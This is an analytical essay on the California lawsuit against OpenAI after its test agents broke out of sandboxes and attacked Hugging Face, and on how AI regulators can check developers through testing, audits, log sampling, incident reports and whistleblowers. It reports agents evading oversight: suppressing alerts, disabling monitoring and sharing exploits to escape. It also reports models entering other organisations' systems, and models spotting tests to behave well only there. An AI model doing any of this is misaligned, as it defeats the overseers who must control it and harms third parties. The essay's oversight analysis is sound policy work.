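The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties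 would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled, but for a company of OpenAI's size the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

Press reports of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53. The state might still rely on that law, since breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice. But the state can prove that a company misled the public without proving that it broke a particular promise in its framework, which may help when the framework is full of phrases like "in some cases". The court also doesn't need to decide whether OpenAI had to publish the missing risk tiers.

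OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, since Anthropic has also disclosed incidents involving its own agents. But even if it is, OpenAI's statements about its own testing could still have been misleading, as alleged.

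The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, but the attorney general's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

### Show, honest failure or runaway capability?

Bonta blames a culture that puts growth before safety, which implies that OpenAI's assurances were partly for show. OpenAI blames gaps in its controls and the growing abilities of its models. These explanations can all be partly true, and they fit different parts of the record.

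OpenAI's controls seem to have been more than paperwork. OpenAI had built sandboxes, its security tools raised alerts and its staff shut down a compromised server within hours of finding the intrusion. A firm that wanted only the appearance of safety would have little reason to pay for all this. But the published monitoring results may have made OpenAI's oversight look better than it was for research tests, and OpenAI resumed those tests two days after discovering a serious compromise. Any such gap between the published results and the actual oversight could have been unintentional, if the people who wrote the framework did not know which tests lacked monitoring.

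An honest failure explains the missed warnings better. On-call staff saw a single odd test and missed the pattern going back to May. The leaders responsible for incidents did not know how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI also unintentionally gave agents tasks that may have been impossible. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Honest mistakes can still be serious, as the Nimrod case showed.

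The sandboxes failed partly because the agents had become more capable. The agents found unknown flaws in software, shared what they learned and reached goals that the investigators thought no single agent could have reached. OpenAI wrote that it had designed the controls based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

This excuse has limits. The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had reason to expect skilled attacks from inside the sandbox. OpenAI had already described, in its May framework, a tier of models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, but its defences against its own models had not kept up with that ability.

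OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitors it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. If so, the technology to catch these agents was within reach, and the failure was not using it more widely. However, OpenAI made this claim when it already knew what to look for. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This gives more support to the idea that capabilities are outgrowing controls, and makes it less certain that the new monitors would have worked.

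The evidence so far suggests that honest failure is the best explanation for the missed warnings, and that growing AI capability contributed to the escape. The case against deliberate cosmetic compliance is weaker than it looks because it depends on OpenAI's account of its own response.

#### Evidence that could decide between them

Internal records from before July would help most. If safety staff had asked for monitoring of research tests and managers had refused because it would slow the work, that would support Bonta's account. If nobody had thought of it, the failure would look more like an honest mistake. Records of the June decision to let the test continue could show what the on-call team knew and whether anyone feared the consequences of stopping it.

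An experiment could help show whether weak controls or growing capability better explains the July escape. Researchers would rebuild the July environment on a sealed network and run older, less capable models in it. If those models also escaped, the controls were already too weak for the models OpenAI had been testing for some time. If only the newest models escaped, capability would be the better explanation. If an older model had a 1% chance of escaping in each independent run, 300 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape.

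Investigators could check whether July was typical by examining the other incidents. For each of the 80 or more losses of control, they could record how long the agent acted before anyone noticed, whether an alert went off and whether staff stopped the test. If staff repeatedly decided to carry on after similar alerts, those decisions would be hard to explain as isolated mistakes.

METR has called for independent investigations that go further than its own short one. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

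### When the rules cost something

OpenAI has also restricted its own work, which is evidence that its safety rules are not purely cosmetic. Unlike writing a framework, which costs little, leaving a training run idle delays a product and wastes expensive computing time.

The most telling example may be OpenAI's decision to pause staff access to a model built for long tasks. The pause began before the Hugging Face attack became public, so it can't have been a reaction to that publicity. But it followed a failure of OpenAI's existing tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the model had passed those tests and then misbehaved in use in ways they had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests and monitoring.

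OpenAI's later restrictions were larger. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It later restricted access to GPT-6 Astra and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

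A company facing lawsuits and angry customers might do all this even if it cared little about safety, so restrictions imposed after a scandal are weaker evidence of concern for safety than restrictions imposed before one. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI about what it paused and why. Pausing one project may be a small sacrifice if the company moves the computers and staff to another. A regulator could check for this in computing records, but a reader of a blog post cannot.

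OpenAI now requires safety cases and stage reviews for training, which could address the weakness exposed in July. Before a training run, staff would have to explain why they expect the sandbox to hold and what they will do if an agent gets out. A useful safety case for the July tests would have had to mention the shared server and the unmonitored reasoning, and reviewers could have asked about both. After the compromise on 5 July, and before letting the tests resume, they could also have asked which assumptions in the safety case were now false.

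The requirement would achieve much less if the team that wants to start the run writes the safety case and the reviewers share that team's deadline. OpenAI's leadership could still overrule its Safety Advisory Group. One sign that the reviews matter would be a record of runs that OpenAI delayed or redesigned because a safety case failed, especially in months when no incident was in the news.

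## What could an AI regulator check besides documents?

An AI regulator could run its own tests on a model, read a random sample of the developer's internal logs, and listen to people who can contradict the developer, such as victims and employees. The European Union has had the legal power to do some of this since August 2026, but so far it has mainly sent written questions. New York City relied on published audits when it regulated hiring software, and the results were poor.

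### New York's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor check them for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tools. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 per day.

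The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is their rate divided by the men's, 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

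*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

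These low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not apply to them.

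An employer with no audit on its website might not use a tool the law covers, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have put the audit where nobody would find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. The adoption gap here comes from the law's scope, which lets each employer decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

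Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit in which the audit is evidence could cost far more. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were that low. If 60 of 100 audited tools failed the 0.8 test, and employers posted all 40 good audits but only one bad one, about 98% of the posted audits would show a passing result.

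Even a posted audit can omit important data. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits by November 2024 and warned that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data were counted. In their example, a tool advanced 40 of the 100 women counted, giving them a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 women had applied without stating their sex and the tool had advanced 10 of them, the true rate for women would be 50 in 150, and their ratio would fall to 0.67. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones, so nobody could easily see whether a tool had improved.

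According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also did not specify how the auditor should get access to the tool, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

### What the city's regulator missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had arranged for technical help from another city office but rarely used it.

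Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit. The department therefore focused on employers that had at least tried to comply, while a company that posted nothing faced little risk of enforcement.

Otherwise the department waited for complaints and received very few, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants seldom know what software rejected them, so they would have trouble complaining anyway.

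The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to study why so few people complained.

The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. Under the settlement, workers can send details of their trips directly to the department, whose analysts can use them to look for violations. DoorDash cannot edit those reports, so they are a better check than anything it posts on its website.

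### Is a developer easier to inspect than a factory?

A regulator can check a developer's claims about a model by running the model again, which it can't do with last month's chemical process. Suppose a developer reports that its model complies with 1% of one kind of dangerous request. The regulator sends the same model 1,000 new requests of that kind, and the model complies with 30. If the developer's figure were right, a result that bad would occur less than once in a million tries. The regulator must be sure it is testing the version the public uses. The developer could help by registering a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do.

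Computers also record much of what a model does, so an AI inspector could read the previous day's logs. A food inspector who arrives when the production line is idle has missed what happened the day before. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator could examine each company closely every year, which would be impractical with 25,000 chemical facilities.

Other differences favour the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. A model that misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, would misbehave in only 0.5% of tests.

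Developers also change their systems within weeks, so an inspection report can be out of date before it is finished. Most people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them. A regulator can borrow some of that expertise, but New York's department had technical help available and didn't use it.

### Testing the model itself

Government testing is best at finding an outcome gap. Even if a developer has installed every safeguard it promised, a tester can check whether those safeguards stop anyone.

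The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. For these evaluations, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. A draft of the detailed rules also listed model weights and the computers that host the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

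The AI Office may start an evaluation only when the information it has requested is insufficient or its scientific panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A company that obstructs an evaluation or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

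The office sent its first requests in late August. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Written answers are still documents, but a false answer is riskier for the company than a vague blog post.

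In September, asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or, in extreme cases, even recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October it had not found a breach or imposed a penalty over the agent incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The Commission's most useful power is to evaluate models itself, but it does not appear to have announced any such evaluation.

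It is also unclear whether that power covers a model that OpenAI never meant to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers say the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the office could punish a developer for a weak sandbox after a model escapes, but would have trouble inspecting the sandbox beforehand.

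OpenAI has proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US federal body, to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the plan could be the start of an acceptable deal if the details are good. He worries that fines would be too small to matter, that the federal government might not enforce the law, and that states would lose the right to pass their own laws.

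One argument for testing without a veto comes from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks open testing by a civilian agency is less likely to turn into a licensing system, in which officials decide what companies may build. But if CAISI found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway, the test would help only if someone else could act on the results. Publishing them would at least let customers and courts see what the developer knew.

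Britain's AI Security Institute also tests advanced models, but it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. An institute in that position has to consider whether a developer will refuse access next time if its report is harsh.

A government tester also needs a good sandbox. Punto Informatico reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, included independent evaluators as well as developers when she listed organisations that had lost control of agents.

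### Who picks and pays the auditor?

An outside audit can find a practice gap if the auditor sees internal records and knows what should be in them. OpenAI proposes a federal law that would include independent audits and build on state laws such as Illinois's SB 315. Six technology companies agreed to outside auditing in a White House accord in September 2026, which the Associated Press described as a way for companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company could choose a lenient auditor without breaking the law.

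New York's Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer, but that is not enough to make them independent. The employer still chooses and pays them, and the Comptroller's staff found problems with auditor independence. A registry such as California's can keep unqualified auditors out of the market, but without other rules, a company can still pick the most agreeable auditor on the list.

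The Gujarat experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which the regulator assigns auditors at random, pays them from a central fund and has some of their work repeated, so that no auditor needs to please a developer to get paid. For example, six developers could each pay $5 million a year into the fund. The regulator would assign an auditing team to each developer, spend $27 million on the audits and keep $3 million for a second team to repeat a random sample of the work.

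Nobody has tried this for AI, and it could be harder to arrange than it was for Gujarat's plants. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who upset one could work for others. An AI auditor might have only a few possible clients, and its staff may hope to work for one of them later. Repeat checks also work better for measurements than for judgements, so the fund would work best for audits that include tests of the model.

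### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company could find a gap between the company's framework and its practice while there is still time to close it. METR and Redwood's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator already there in June could have asked why the hacking test was continuing after a security alert and compared the answer with OpenAI's framework.

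Incomplete hazard analyses persisted in American meat plants even though inspectors were on site, so embedded evaluators would need the expertise and authority to challenge what they see. Evaluators who work with the same people for years may also come to share their assumptions.

If the contract lets an evaluator enter any meeting but requires the company's permission to tell a regulator about it, the evaluator works more like a consultant. It would help if evaluators could report to the regulator directly, if someone other than the company paid them, and if they moved to another developer every year or two. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no public record yet of an embedded evaluator delaying a test or a release.

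### Reading a random sample of logs

Logs let a regulator check what happened without being there. Suppose that a developer promises to monitor every test of its agents, and the monitoring fails in a share f of the runs. If the regulator draws n runs at random, the chance that at least one of them includes a failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If monitoring fails in 1% of runs, a sample of 300 runs has a 95% chance of including a failure. If it fails in one run in a million, the same sample has a 0.03% chance, and the regulator would need to sample about three million runs to reach 95%.

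The calculation relies on three assumptions, and a developer could undermine each of them.

- The regulator draws the sample. If the developer chooses the 300 runs, a clean result means almost nothing.
- The logs are complete. The regulator needs a list of all runs, and could compare it with the developer's computing records to see whether any are missing. It also needs logs that the agents could not alter.
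- A failure is recognisable. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the chance of finding one in 300 runs drops from 95% to 78%, and they need about 600 runs to get back to 95%.

The worst failures can be very rare. After OpenAI's attack became public, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports. If each incident took place in a single run, that is about one run in 47,000. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, a regulator would have needed to read about 88,000 runs, or 63% of the archive. (The formula above gives a higher number because it assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole.) Incidents that involved several runs would have been somewhat easier to find.

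Random sampling is therefore a good way to find routine neglect, but it is likely to miss rare disasters. It would probably have exposed OpenAI's lack of reasoning monitors in research tests, because that affected a whole category of runs. A regulator looking for escapes would do better to search for warning signs. If one run in 1,000 made an unexpected connection to the internet, and all three of Anthropic's incidents were among those runs, reviewers would have had to read only about 140 runs to find them.

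A targeted search can find only what someone thought to look for, so a regulator should use both methods. AI tools would do most of the reading, but they make mistakes, and a regulator that borrowed the developer's own tool could miss the same failures the developer missed. The regulator could first test any tool by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the tool finds.

No AI regulator is known to have sampled a developer's logs in this way. The AI Office might try to demand them as information needed to show compliance, but logs from tests of an unreleased model would raise the same legal question as the tests themselves. Developers could reasonably object that logs contain trade secrets and, for products already in use, customers' private conversations. Inspectors could read the logs on the developer's premises and start with those from internal tests, which involve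 no customers.

### Incident reports

An incident report is evidence that a control has failed, so it is useful for finding gaps between practice and outcomes. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen says OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. But in November 2026 she said the Commission could not get an overall picture from the reports and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office had just asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

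She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so a low count of incidents or violations may only reflect poor monitoring.

A regulator can estimate how many incidents a developer has not reported by comparing two lists, much as biologists compare two catches to estimate a fish population. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents. Victims, journalists and security firms have separately identified 10, and four of those are among the developer's 20. The developer has therefore reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it has reported the same share of all incidents, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. The real total is probably higher, because large incidents are likely to be on both lists and small ones on neither.

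Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone, so it does not seem to meet that part of the definition. In August 2026 OpenAI called for the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal closely matches OpenAI's own accident, so it may miss accidents of other kinds. It would still cover training and evaluation, which current rules largely leave out.

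### Employees who know

An employee can reveal any of the three gaps, including decisions that nobody wrote down. Under SB 53, large developers may not stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. They must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, tell the employee who made the report every month what they have done about it, and share reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive it.

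SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that this leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most of the company's staff. Luskin also argues that the law's casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk are too high, and points out that the federal law protecting people who report financial fraud has no monetary threshold. Employees who suffer retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover their legal fees, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly give them a right to back pay or damages.

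Other California laws may protect some of the people SB 53 omits, as Luskin acknowledges. Legislators may also have drawn the group narrowly because wider protection could produce more mistaken reports for a small government office to sort through. But the people who first notice a broken control may have jobs that don't formally involve risk.

Suppose 20 engineers know that nobody is monitoring a certain kind of test, and two of the 20 hold legally protected jobs. Each protected engineer has a 10% chance of reporting the lack of monitoring, each unprotected one has a 1% chance, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9^2 × 0.99^18, or about 32%. If the law protected all 20, the chance would be about 88%.

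The EU's AI Office has opened its own whistleblower tool, which lets employees report concerns without going through their managers. It is too early to know whether they will use it, or whether the office can tell a serious technical complaint from a misunderstanding. A reporting channel would have done little about the alert at OpenAI in June unless someone on the on-call team had thought the decision to continue was wrong.
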